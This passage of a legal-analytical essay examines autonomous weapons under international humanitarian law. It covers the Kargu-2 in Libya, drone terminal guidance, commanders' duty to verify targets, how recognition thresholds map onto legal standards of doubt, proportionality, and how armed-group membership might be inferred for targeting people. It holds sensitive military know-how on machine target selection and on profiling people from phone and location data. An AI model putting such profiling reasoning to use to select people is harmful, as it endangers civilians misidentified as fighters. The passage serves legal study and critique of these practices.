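STM's description suggests a more ordinary weapon. *Slippery Slope* (2021), by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons, quotes the company as saying that the Kargu can "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". Used that way, the drone would not select a target, any more than a cruise missile with preset coordinates does. The panel's phrase was "fire, forget and find". If "find" means that the drone searched around the coordinates for something that fitted a profile, it was selecting a target. STM had no obvious commercial reason to understate its product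 in its marketing, so its wording deserves some weight, but it does not rule out a search mode.

The same table lists an IAI Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, among the weapons transferred to the Tripoli side. The Harpy's manufacturer advertises it as fully autonomous, yet it has received far less attention in this case than the Kargu-2, probably because its targets are radars rather than retreating soldiers.

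### Drones in Ukraine and weapons that might select people

In Ukraine, both sides jam radio links, so a small attack drone may lose its pilot's signal just before it reaches its target. One solution is terminal guidance, in which the pilot finds and marks a vehicle on the video feed and software keeps the drone pointed at it until impact, even if the signal is lost. The drone needs only a recent image of the object the pilot chose, not a library of enemy equipment.

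The technique predates the full-scale war in Ukraine. The American company AeroVironment makes the Switchblade, a loitering munition that the United States agreed in March 2022 to send to Ukraine. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* quotes a 2020 interview in which the company's marketing chief said that the operator indicates what to look at, and the onboard computer flies the munition there and stays locked on the target.

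Re-acquisition is less clear-cut. If smoke hides the marked vehicle for several seconds, the software could mistake a similar one for it, as with the rocket launcher lost behind a hill. If the software will accept any armoured vehicle in view, the drone has begun a category search over a small area. People set beforehand how long and how far the drone may search, and what counts as the same object.

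A report that a drone in Ukraine "found its own target" could mean that it re-acquired a vehicle a pilot had marked or that it searched for one itself. Combat video rarely shows which happened, because the strike looks much the same either way. An investigator would need the drone's settings, a record of its communications link, or testimony from the crew.

The evidence for weapons that select people is even easier to overstate. Watts and Bode classify 13 of their 24 loitering munitions as "anti-personnel systems", including the Kargu-2 and the Russian KUB-BLA. The label describes the kind of target a weapon suits. A soldier with a camera feed can use such a munition against a person without any software that recognises people. Israel's Orbiter 1K is in this group and is also one of the four weapons that SIPRI found could attack autonomously, but SIPRI understood that mode to be for attacking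 air defences.

PAX reports that STM was working on facial recognition for the Kargu. A weapon with that feature might store a list of faces and search for the people they belong to, which would be a significant change from storing a library of radars. A face can help establish who someone is, but not whether that person is still fighting. Work on the feature also does not show that it has been used in an attack, and the UN panel's account of Libya does not mention faces.

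### The systems compared

The table keeps documented use apart from Sari's scenario. For the terminal-guidance drone, it describes the basic technique and not a particular model.

| System | What it stores | What can change after launch | What people decide | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar signatures, search area, ranking rules | Attack stops if the emission stops; some versions have a data link | Types of radar, area, time of launch | Which radar to hit |
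| SPICE-250, documented use | Reference scenes, models of target types | A person can abort or redirect it | Target type and, in standard use, the particular target | Whether an object in view is the assigned target |
| SPICE-250, Sari's scenario | Profiles of several categories, ranking criteria | The weapon ranks and tracks what it finds | Categories, profiles, required certainty, ranking criteria | Which objects qualify and which to hit |
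| Naval Strike Missile | Silhouettes and infrared models of ships | Unclear | Ship types, engagement zones, other limits | Which ship fits, and where to hit it |
| Brimstone, area search | Features of armoured vehicles, search area | An operator can guide it by laser | Target type and area | Which vehicle to hit |
| Phalanx | Threat parameters | Radar tracks the target continuously | Parameters, and when to use the gun | Which incoming object to fire at |
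| Kargu-2 in Libya | Unknown; STM describes target coordinates | Unknown; the panel reports that it needed no data link | Unknown beyond the programming | Unknown |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Image of the marked object | Tracking follows the object | Which object to hit | How to stay on it, and whether a re-acquired object is the same one |

The column on changes after launch is probably the least reliable. Companies are fairly open about range and warheads, but customers may order different data links, and crews can change settings between flights. According to SIPRI, for example, the Brimstone missile has no mode in which a person must approve the attack, yet an operator may choose to guide it with a laser, and no one can tell from the wreckage which way its crew used it.

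## Whether a commander can verify targets before launch

A crew that launches a Harpy can know a good deal about the type of radar it will hit without knowing anything about the particular radar. Whether the law allows this depends largely on Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. It requires the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it to do "everything feasible" to check that each target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or anything under special protection, and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids the attack. According to Sari, this duty, which lawyers call target verification, is also customary law, so it binds states that never ratified the Protocol.

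Sari argues that the duty to verify targets concerns particular people and objects. A commander may know that rocket launchers are military by nature without knowing whether a particular vehicle is a launcher or a lorry. Case law supports this reading. In a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the Yugoslavia tribunal did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In a later case, the tribunal's appeal judges held that the kind of zone in which attacks fell did not make them lawful, and that what mattered was the status of the people attacked in each incident.

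Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a SIPRI report also called *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, note that some states take a looser view and treat anyone or anything inside a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", as a presumptive target. If this view were legally correct, a commander could verify targets before launch just by defining the area. That is hard to reconcile with the Dubrovnik judgment, which did not treat everything inside the city walls as a target even though they marked a clear boundary.

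Commanders must do everything feasible to verify targets, where "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. When states negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, they rejected a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified military objectives, because Britain and others thought it unrealistic. A commander who checks carefully and turns out to be wrong has not necessarily broken the rule.

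The duty to verify targets also continues until the attack. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit using it has moved out. Under the manual, anyone with some discretion over the attack is responsible, from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. When an autonomous weapon makes the final match to a target, no soldier decides whether to open fire.

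### The four parts of the duty

Sari divides verification into four steps. The attacker gathers information about the possible target, assesses the reliability of that information, classifies the target under the law, and confirms that the target about to be hit is the one examined in the earlier steps. In NATO's deliberate cycle, analysts do most of the gathering, quality control tests the intelligence, the validation board makes the legal classification, and the crew confirms the individual target through positive identification. The duty is complete only at the last step, because until then staff have been working from a file about the target.

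The table shows how the four parts apply to a radar-hunting weapon like the Harpy and to Sari's hypothetical weapon that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns.

| Part of the duty | Radar-hunting weapon | Search for several vehicle types |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People collect signatures; the weapon detects emissions in the area | People collect data on each type; the weapon's sensor detects vehicles in the area |
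| Assessing reliability | People set the confidence required; the weapon scores each signal | People set the confidence required; the weapon scores each vehicle's appearance |
| Legal classification | People, for hostile radars as a category | People, for each category of vehicle |
| Confirming the individual target | The weapon, when it finds a match | The weapon, when it finds a match and by tracking the vehicle until impact |

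The vehicle-hunting weapon must do more of the verification, although the two columns look alike. It relies on appearance, which is only a proxy for what makes a vehicle a lawful target, and it has to keep tracking the right vehicle while others drive past. Sari adds that if such a weapon adjusted its own target profiles in flight, it would also begin to revise the legal classification.

The table probably overstates the machine's abilities in two places, the first of which is reliability. A match score measures how closely a signal resembles a library entry, not whether the signal is credible, so a good decoy transmitter would score very well. Under an expert manual on air and missile warfare that Sari cites, attackers should allow for enemy disinformation. Sari accepts elsewhere that judging the credibility of intelligence is hard to automate, so it seems generous to credit a Harpy with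 fulfilling much of this part of the duty.

The other is legal classification, which Sari treats as complete before launch. The ICRC stresses that an object stops being a military objective once its destruction no longer offers a definite military advantage. A working launcher will usually pass this test, but one that its crew has stripped and abandoned may not, even though it belongs to the same category and has the same shape. People can therefore classify the category in advance, but whether an individual vehicle is a military objective remains partly open until the strike.

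### The case for deciding at activation

The ICRC argues that people must make all the legal judgments about an attack before they activate the weapon. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstractions, so people have to make the decisions, and Article 57 is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective.

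By definition, no person intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated and before it strikes. If only people can make the legal assessment, they have to make it before activation. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that began when somebody activated the weapon. It compares these weapons to mines. A 1996 treaty protocol applies several of the usual rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, before anyone sets it off.

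When activating the weapon, the commander must assess every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and time. It considers an attack on troop carriers indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon, or if the commander does not know what else might trigger it.

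Sari objects to both halves of the argument. The first objection is that the line between technical and legal work is unclear, because a weapon that detects a signal and scores it against a library is already doing part of what Article 57 requires. The more serious objection is that the duty is to verify a specific target, and the operator has none to verify at activation. If the weapon chooses a radar three hours later, nobody could have classified that radar when the weapon was activated.

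Anyone who reserves legal assessments to people must therefore either conclude that no weapon that selects its own targets is ever lawful, since a person can never complete the duty to verify targets, or accept that a machine may do part of the legal assessment. The ICRC would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, so it takes neither position.

The ICRC has a better answer to this than Sari allows, because a commander can verify a target without knowing that the weapon will hit it. Suppose surveillance has established that the only vessels in a patch of sea are four enemy warships, and that no others can arrive within the hour. A commander who launches a ship-hunting missile into that area doesn't know which of the four it will hit, but has checked them all, so whichever one it hits has been verified.

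Verification before launch works best, however, when the weapon has the least left to choose. Knowing every vessel in the area comes close to preselecting the targets, and a weapon used this way might not count as autonomous under the June 2026 negotiating text. If the area is larger or the flight longer, the commander can only forecast that nothing except launchers will match the profile. That forecast may be good, but on this point Sari is right that predicting what a weapon will find is not the same as verifying what it has found.

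Because the attacker chooses the weapon, the ICRC does not accept that a forecast is enough just because nothing more is feasible once the weapon has flown out of reach. If another weapon would have let a person intervene and prevent civilian harm, and using it was feasible, the law may require the attacker to use it. Sari similarly argues that where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part in verification, other things being equal.

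The two positions are also closer on timing than the dispute suggests. The ICRC thinks the commander's responsibilities continue after launch. It recognises a duty to call off an attack once it is clear that the target is not a military one, and it wants weapons designed so that a person can monitor them and step in. The two sides disagree about whether a sufficiently capable machine may complete the verification when nobody is watching, which Sari would allow and the ICRC would not.

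### Whether the law reserves the judgment to people

In a 2016 chapter that Sari cites, the international lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law of armed conflict requires attackers to exercise discretion, which automated systems cannot do. The ICRC avoids this conclusion. Lieblich and Benvenisti are at least consistent, but their argument would apply to a weapon searching an empty sea as much as to one searching a town, and most states do not accept it.

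Others find no requirement in the text that a human take these precautions. Sari quotes William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, who reads Article 57 as "agnostic" about whether a human being or some other entity takes them. Tim McFarland, another legal scholar, finds no explicit requirement that a person rather than software complete each step of a targeting process. Sari agrees, and adds that the French version of the Protocol refers to those who plan an attack with a phrase that need not mean natural persons. This last point is weak, because the negotiators were writing in the 1970s and had little reason to choose their wording with software in mind.

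Boothby is less permissive than the quotation suggests. He also thinks that autonomous attack decisions are unlikely to comply with the targeting rules for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places with no civilians, and that a force should send a manned mission if it can verify the target that way but not with an autonomous mission. A gap in the text can show that delegation is not forbidden in principle, but not that any existing machine is good enough.

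On the other side, Damian Copeland, whom Sari also cites, notes that some rules use words such as "recognise" and "doubt", which seem to describe human thought. An example is the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt, which also covers objects normally used for civilian purposes. Sari replies that the presumption sets out what must happen when there is too little information, without specifying who must notice. A weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence drops below a set level produces the required result.

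Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac found the same split among governments. Some see automating a legal judgment as a technical problem that becomes harder as the target and its surroundings become more complex. Others hold that these judgments depend on context and values, so people must make them however good the technology gets. Both groups expect the user to foresee whether the weapon's effects could be unlawful. They would probably agree about most weapons in service today, but their disagreement will matter more as recognition software improves.

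### Wood on distinction and expected mistakes

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Wood (2026) argues that the principle of distinction governs what people do with weapons, so lawfulness depends on how a particular weapon is used. Many critics say that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Wood argues that this misreads the law, since a rifle or a bomb cannot tell them apart at all.

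Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that might mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks. This does not make the weapon itself unlawful, but using it near a building site might be unlawful, depending on the importance of destroying the tanks, the risk to civilians, and whether a more discriminating weapon is available.

In a longer example from Wood, an enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. Wood stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb that kills everyone in the building, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone makes mistakes, such as taking a mop for a rifle, and the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians. Wood concludes that the attacker must use the drone, because it achieves the same result with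 fewer civilian deaths.

One could object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone selects the cleaner and shoots. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and cannot "attack" anyone in the legal sense. The drone executes a process that a person started, and in both cases that person directed the weapon at a command centre.

The example is persuasive as a comparison between two bad options, and it refutes the claim that any weapon that makes recognition errors is unlawful. It is less useful for judging verification, because the attacker has already selected the building, so people have verified the main target before launch. A weapon searching ten kilometres of countryside has no equivalent of the command centre. The example also gives the attacker only two choices. If someone could look at the drone's video before each shot, the duty to do everything feasible might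 require that check, which might save the cleaner with the mop.

Wood is closer to the ICRC than to Sari on timing. If a weapon only executes a process, everything of legal importance happens when a person decides to deploy it, which is roughly the ICRC's view. Wood and the ICRC disagree about foreseeable mistakes. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to send a weapon after troop carriers where civilian vehicles will probably trigger it, whatever the military advantage. Wood would count the civilian vehicles as expected harm and weigh them against the advantage. The ICRC's view fits Article 57 better here, because the article treats verifying the target and limiting incidental harm as separate duties. If every foreseeable misidentification counted as incidental harm, the duty to verify would add little.

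### How certainty becomes a threshold

No attacker is ever completely certain, so the law needs some standard of doubt, and states have not agreed on one. Sari collects the main versions:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary of 1987 | Even slight doubt requires more information |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful |
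| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| United States | An honest belief held in good faith, not mere speculation |

States have widely rejected the "slight doubt" standard as unrealistic. Some scholars think it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty, because the level required should depend on how much the attack matters and how much harm an error would cause. A soldier can adjust that level from moment to moment, but designers must give an autonomous weapon a number, or at least a rule that produces one.

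Recognition software usually gives each object a score, and the weapon attacks only if the score exceeds a threshold that people have set. How often a match is right also depends on what else is in the area, so a score of 90 per cent does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent probability that the target is lawful, and a threshold set at that level would not necessarily satisfy these states.

Suppose an area contains 10 rocket launchers and 90 lorries. At the chosen threshold, the software matches 90 per cent of launchers and mistakenly matches 5 per cent of lorries. On average it will match 9 launchers and 4.5 lorries, so about two in three matches will be correct. In a busier district with 10 launchers and 490 lorries, the same weapon at the same threshold will match an average of 9 launchers and 24.5 lorries, and only about 27 per cent of its matches will be correct.

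The proportion of matches that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the proportion of vehicles that are launchers, *d* is the rate at which the software matches launchers, and *f* is the rate at which it mistakenly matches lorries. A commander needs to estimate *p* for the place and time of the attack from current intelligence, because the weapon's test results cannot supply it.

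In the quieter area, the weapon would meet Norway's standard. It would probably not meet the French one, because a one-in-three chance of hitting a lorry is hard to describe as reasonable certainty, and a British commander might well call the same odds substantial doubt. In the busier district, it would fail even the Norwegian standard. The American standard is the hardest to express as a number because it concerns what the commander honestly believes. Under it, test results would matter mainly as evidence of what the commander knew.

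Raising the threshold reduces mistaken matches but causes the weapon to miss more launchers. If a stricter setting matched only 60 per cent of launchers and 0.5 per cent of lorries, the weapon in the busier district would match 6 launchers and about 2.5 lorries. About 71 per cent of its matches would then be correct, but it would miss four launchers out of ten. Whoever sets the threshold makes a legal and military judgment about whether to accept this trade-off, even if they do not think of it as a legal decision.

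Sari argues that a threshold can satisfy the rule on doubt if a reasonable commander would accept its level in the circumstances. That seems right, but it means the threshold has to suit the place and the particular attack. A factory setting or a single number approved for every mission would not be enough.

### Proportionality without a known target

Even a correctly verified target may be unlawful to attack. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the expected harm and the anticipated advantage depend on the actual target.

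The Harpy's seeker would treat two enemy radars of the same type alike, because its library has one entry for both. But one radar might stand on a bare ridge and cover a route that bombers will use tonight, while the other stands on the roof of an apartment block and covers a route they finished using yesterday. Destroying the radar on the ridge would probably be lawful, but destroying the one on the roof could kill families for almost no military advantage.

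Sari concludes that nobody can complete the proportionality assessment until the weapon has selected a target. The same is true of two related precautions: choosing a method of attack that limits civilian harm, and choosing the target whose attack endangers civilians least when several offer a similar advantage. If the weapon ranks its own targets, a person cannot make that last choice before launch.

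The ICRC requires the commander to make sure in advance that every possible strike would be proportionate. This is more workable than Sari suggests, because a commander can sometimes estimate the most civilian harm a strike could cause without knowing the target. If there are no civilians or civilian objects in the area, expected civilian harm is close to zero whichever radar the weapon hits. Advance assessment can therefore be reasonable on open water, or in a desert that the force has watched for days.

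Requiring a commander to approve every possible strike before launch does not work in a city. The worst possible strike there is on an apartment block, so the commander could not launch at all, even if nearly all the radars stand on bare ridges outside town. The ICRC would accept that result, and wants to confine these weapons to places without civilians. But when several weapons attack radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, it lets the commander judge the military value of each strike in light of the whole operation.

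### Three ways out

Sari sees three ways to carry out any of these duties that remain after launch: bring a person back into the attack, automate the judgment, or program the weapon to disengage when civilians may be at risk.

Returning the decision to a person is, in theory, the safest of the three options. The weapon finds a possible target, sends its data to an operator, and waits. The data has to show what the operator needs to know. If a Harpy sends only "hostile radar, 98 per cent", the operator can't see the apartment block underneath, so the weapon would need a camera as well as a link. The link also has to withstand jamming, and the target has to stay in place while the operator checks it.

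Sari objects that a human check will almost certainly slow the attack down. How much that matters depends on the weapon. A ship's gun has seconds to stop a missile, and waiting for a person to approve the shot could get the crew killed. The objection is weaker for a loitering munition that can circle for hours, although its target may still switch off or drive away. For such weapons, the main obstacle is more likely to be the lack of a reliable communications link, and a force that knows this before launch can consider it when choosing a weapon.

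Automating the proportionality judgment would avoid the delay. Software could in principle estimate how many people are near a target and compare the number with a limit set by the commander, much as NATO's sample table for urgent targets gives a permitted level of collateral damage in each row. But expected casualties must be weighed against the military advantage, which changes with the battle, and deciding whether they are "excessive" is a value judgment. Sari reports near universal agreement that current AI cannot make that judgment. A fixed limit would also assume that every target in a category is worth the same number of lives, which is plainly false of the two radars.

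Disengagement requires less advanced technology because the weapon abandons the attack whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians, without weighing that risk against military advantage. The weapon would therefore abandon many lawful attacks, and Sari accepts that this would severely limit its usefulness. An enemy that learned of the setting could also protect its launchers by parking them beside houses, which is unlawful but does happen.

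More basically, the weapon has to detect the civilians. A seeker that receives only radar emissions cannot do this. A camera can pick out people in a street, but not a family asleep indoors or someone who will walk round the corner in ten seconds. Sari notes that avoiding harm to civilian objects is even harder than avoiding harm to civilians. To avoid harming people it cannot detect, the system would have to disengage near any building that might be occupied. If it followed this rule strictly, it would almost never fire in a town. It could fire fairly often in a desert, but a commander there could have made much the same judgment before launch.

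## Attacking people because of the group they belong to

A rocket launcher is a military objective by its nature, whether or not its crew is about to fire it. The law treats soldiers in roughly the same way. Their enemy may attack them because they belong to the armed forces, even while they sleep, queue for food or play football. Lawyers call this targeting by status. A civilian becomes a lawful target only by taking a direct part in hostilities.

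The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015, updated December 2016) gives two reasons for the rule. First, an armed force is hostile as an organisation, and an enemy may impute that hostility to each member. Second, the organisation can give any member a combat role at any time, so even a clerk may be sent to fight the next day. The second reason is better because it covers the reluctant conscript and depends on a fact about armies, their power to order members to fight.

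In American practice, certain officials may declare an enemy force hostile, and troops may then fire on its members without waiting for a hostile act. One example on a card for soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division in Iraq in 2003 was an unarmed enemy soldier who sees an American and only stares, and the instruction was to shoot him. The officials make the category choice when they declare the force hostile, and the soldier on the scene makes the individual choice.

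An autonomous weapon could take over that second step, and status seems easy to record in a database because it usually lasts for months or years. The weapon would only have to establish that a sleeping man belongs to the enemy army, not interpret what he is doing. But according to *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025), states cannot make more people lawful targets by designating them, so an entry on a target list is only a claim that someone is a member.

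Lawyers also disagree about whether membership is enough to justify an attack. The ICRC's 2009 *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* limits force against lawful targets to what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose. On that view, a patrol that could safely seize a lone sleeping sentry might have to take him prisoner. A force that sends a loitering munition has already decided against capture, because the munition cannot take prisoners.

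### Who belongs to a state's armed forces

Article 43 of Additional Protocol I defines a state's armed forces broadly, as all organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to the state for its subordinates' conduct. For regular forces, domestic law usually determines who is a member, and the state shows membership by placing people in permanent units with uniforms, insignia and equipment. Police and border guards also count if the state has incorporated their units into its armed forces. Police in similar uniforms can therefore be lawful targets in one country and civilians in another, so a weapon cannot determine their status from camera images alone.

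Article 4A of the Third Geneva Convention sets out who becomes a prisoner of war on capture. Militias and volunteer corps outside the regular army qualify if they have a responsible commander, wear a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, carry their arms openly and follow the laws of war. The ICRC treats these as conditions for prisoner-of-war status, not for membership of the armed forces. Otherwise a militia could gain civilian protection from attack by dressing as civilians.

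Article 4A also gives prisoner-of-war status to some people who remain civilians, such as contractors accompanying an army and the crews of merchant ships. A target list based on the prisoner-of-war categories would include protected civilians and omit some lawful targets.

Medical and religious personnel are the main exception to the rule that an enemy may attack members of the armed forces because of their membership. The enemy may not attack an army surgeon or chaplain unless they commit hostile or harmful acts outside their medical or religious role. Army cooks and clerks have no such protection. A target list copied from captured personnel files would need a separate field for medical and religious personnel, and a weapon that recognised only the uniform could not distinguish them from other soldiers.

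Participants in a *levée en masse* are one small category of people who cannot be listed in advance. They are inhabitants of territory not yet occupied who spontaneously take up arms when an invader approaches, before they have had time to form regular units. If they carry arms openly and respect the laws of war, they are not civilians, but they have not joined any organization that keeps a list of its members.

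### Two tests for armed groups

Armed groups seldom keep membership lists that their enemies can consult. Grimal and Pollard point out in *“Embodied AI” and the Direct Participation in Hostilities* that most professional soldiers wear a uniform to distinguish themselves from civilians, whereas fighters in non-state groups may try to look like civilians. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as membership before anyone can record it.

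The ICRC distinguishes a non-state party from its fighting forces. An insurgent movement may have political and humanitarian wings, whose staff are civilians. Only its armed wing is an organised armed group, and only people with a continuous combat function belong to that group. A person has this function if their lasting role involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of direct participation in hostilities.

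A recruit meets the test once the group has trained and equipped him to fight, even before his first attack. Someone who trained with the group and then went home is a civilian until it calls him back. Trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also take a direct part in the fighting. The same applies to people who make or smuggle weapons outside a specific operation. The ICRC rejects family ties and "abstract affiliation" as tests because they are prone to error and abuse.

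The Department of Defense accepts either formal or functional membership of a group as grounds for attack. Signs of formal membership include a rank, an oath, a uniform or the group's own documents. Since members often hide these, its manual also lists indirect signs, such as entering safehouses closed to outsiders, using the group's clandestine routes, or travelling with its members in remote areas. Functional members have no formal tie but are integrated into the group. They might follow its directions, fight for it often enough, or do work similar to combat, combat support or combat service support in a state's army. People who only sympathise with the group do not count as members. Including combat service support widens the category most, because it covers much of the routine work of keeping an army supplied.

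Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the two documents, one written by a private organisation and the other by a state that had been at war for more than fifteen years. Neither is a treaty. The ICRC's mission is to protect people from war, while the Pentagon was writing for its own troops, and these different purposes probably shaped their tests.

Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group* contains objections to each test. Under the ICRC's test, someone who builds roadside bombs for a group, but not for any specific operation, remains a civilian, even though the group's attacks depend on those bombs. The test also creates an imbalance, since insurgents may attack an army's supply staff but the army may not attack theirs.

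The bomb-maker is a serious problem for the ICRC's position, but its different treatment of armies and insurgent groups is easier to defend. An army can order its cook to the front, while an insurgent group's cook may be a villager who has never held a rifle and could refuse. The Pentagon argues that an organisation can assign any of its members to combat, but this applies to the insurgent cook only if the group has that power.

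Just Security considers the American approach reasonable overall but its indicators too broad. Several come from court cases about whether the United States could detain particular men at Guantánamo Bay. A state has wider legal grounds for detaining people than for killing them, and American courts generally defer to the government on national security. The judges who called a stay in an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence of membership were considering foreigners who had travelled to Afghanistan and were unlikely to have ended up there by mistake. In a town that an armed group governs, residents may have little choice but to use its guesthouses and roads.

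The American test can also create the opposite imbalance, because a contractor who feeds a state's army remains a civilian, while someone who feeds an armed group might count as a member. Just Security also objects to the idea of imputed hostility, because groups often force people, including children, to join. Recruits forced to join are lawful targets if they fight under the group's command, whatever they intend.

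Leaving the group is difficult too. The Department of Defense puts the burden on former members to show the opposing forces, clearly and affirmatively, that they have left. A person who still lives under the group's control may not be able to renounce it in public. In a target database, this rule would keep a person's entry active until they did something that the opposing forces noticed and accepted as proof of leaving.

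### Four people in one group

Suppose an insurgent group controls a town. One member has fought in six ambushes. A cook makes meals at the group's camp every day, and a recruiter persuades young men to join. A mechanic guards the group's weapons store two nights a week. The table applies both tests to all four people, assuming the cook and the recruiter have no other role.

| Person | ICRC test | American test | What the database would have to record |
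|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Member | Member | A lasting combat role |
| Cook | Civilian | Probably a member, if integrated into the group | Any fighting role, and whether the cook works under the group's orders |
| Recruiter | Civilian | Probably a member, if acting under the group's command | Any fighting role, and the recruiter's place in the command structure |
| Part-time guard | Depends on the purpose and regularity of the guarding | Probably a member | Whom the guard is there to stop, how regularly, and under whose orders |

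The two tests clearly agree only about the fighter. Cooking for the troops is a support task in a state's army, so the full-time camp cook probably meets the American test. The case of a baker who sells bread to the camp is less clear, and Just Security criticizes the manual for having no caveat for people who support a group only loosely, for example by providing food. The recruiter does a job that soldiers do in many armies, and the Pentagon treats doing such a job as another sign of membership.

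The guard is the hardest case. The ICRC counts defending a military objective against enemy attack as direct participation in hostilities, but not protecting it from ordinary thieves, and the line between the two may be thin. If the mechanic's regular job is to hold off army raids, he probably has a continuous combat function, and the army could attack him even when he is off duty at his garage. If he filled in once for a sick friend, he would lose his protection from attack only for that shift. If he is there to stop thieves, he keeps it. A drone's camera would show a man with a rifle beside a door in all three cases.

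A database field that reads only "member: yes" doesn't show which membership test someone applied. This could matter in a coalition, since some American allies follow an approach like the ICRC's. An American list might include cooks and recruiters, whom these allies would regard as civilians. Before using the list, an ally would need to know each person's role and the evidence for it.

### Evidence of membership and things that go with it

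Records are good evidence that a person belongs to a group when they capture part of what makes someone a member, or something people do because they are members. Software can also find patterns in records of features that members happen to share with their neighbours, but those records are not good evidence of membership.

A uniform is strong evidence of membership because a state issues it to show who belongs to its forces. For armed groups, the ICRC accepts uniforms, distinctive signs and certain weapons as possible evidence of a combat function. It also accepts repeated participation in attacks, if the circumstances show a lasting role. Repeated participation would identify a fighter who dressed like everyone else, but an analyst would need reliable evidence that the same man took part in each attack.

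In *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note, Article 36 argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. The mechanic at the weapons store is an example, because these data would not show why he is there.

Location helps when the place is closed to outsiders and the analyst knows what the person does there. The cook's phone will be at the camp every day, probably more often than the fighter's. Without more information, its location shows where the cook works but is little evidence of a role in combat. A phone near the camp might also belong to someone who lives next door.

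Neither the ICRC's guidance nor the Pentagon's indicators mention a person's pattern of phone contacts. An intercepted order could show that someone acts under the group's command, but a record of contact between two phones is much weaker evidence. A recruiter may call more members than a fighter does, so software that ranked people by their contacts could rank the recruiter higher. A doctor, a landlord or the sister of two fighters might also rank high. Family ties, which the ICRC rejects as a test, would then affect the ranking through the phone data, even if no one entered them.

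Age and sex are not part of either test. If most of the group's fighters are young men, both features will correlate with membership, but most young men in the town may have nothing to do with the group. Article 36 points to criticism of American "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men who showed characteristics associated with terrorist activity. Critics said the categories used in these strikes were gendered and racialised, and weakened the protection of civilian men of military age.

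Adding more features does not necessarily solve the problem. A young man who lives beside the camp may match on age, sex, location and phone contacts, but the last two matches could both result from his address. Software that counted them as independent evidence would greatly overestimate the chance that he is a member. The proportion of members in the population also matters, as it did for launchers among lorries.

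### A list of members and a profile of members

When a weapon uses a list of identified group members, people have chosen each target, because analysts have already judged, rightly or wrongly, that each person on the list belongs to the group. If the weapon uses a profile instead, anyone who matches it counts as a member, and nobody has considered the evidence about that particular person.

It can be hard to tell from a finished database whether analysts investigated each person on a list or software selected them using a profile. Software might apply a profile to the phone records of a whole town and produce a list of names, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did on a larger scale. A commander who received the names could easily assume that analysts had investigated each person. To find out, the commander would have to ask for the evidence behind a few entries. If there is only a score,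 a profile produced the list, and its accuracy depends on how well the profile's features indicate group membership.

Profiles are easier to justify when the enemy wears uniforms. If only enemy troops are present in a trench line, a weapon that recognises their uniform relies on a feature meant to show membership, which makes it closer to the Harpy than to software that analyses phone contacts. It would still have to recognise surgeons, chaplains, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

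### Objections to profiling people

Article 36 wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such weapons may hit the wrong ones. Its deeper objection, which would remain even if every match were correct, is that killing a person requires a human reason that takes account of that person and the circumstances. The law permits an attack on an enemy soldier but does not require it, so a patrol that finds one asleep can leave him alone. A weapon programmed to attack every match turns that permission into a requirement and reduces the soldier to a set of sensor readings.

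Schmitt and Thurnher both taught law at the US Naval War College but wrote *Out of the Loop* (2013) in a personal capacity. They argue that no autonomous weapon is entirely free of humans, because someone sets its parameters and someone decides to use it in a particular place. So a human reason for the attack does exist, but it concerns a category of people and was formed before the encounter. They also warn that a ban could rule out weapons that might harm fewer civilians than existing ones. This benefit was speculative in 2013, since by their own account no fully autonomous weapon had yet gone beyond the design stage.

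Artillery poses another difficulty for Article 36, because a gunner who shells a barracks does not consider each soldier asleep inside. Article 36 could answer that the gunner chose that barracks at that hour, while it objects to attacks whose planners do not specify the time and place. That difference is real, but it mainly concerns control. The soldiers received no more individual consideration than if an autonomous weapon had killed them. The appeal to dignity is therefore weak on its own, and stronger when it rests on the lost opportunity to hold back.

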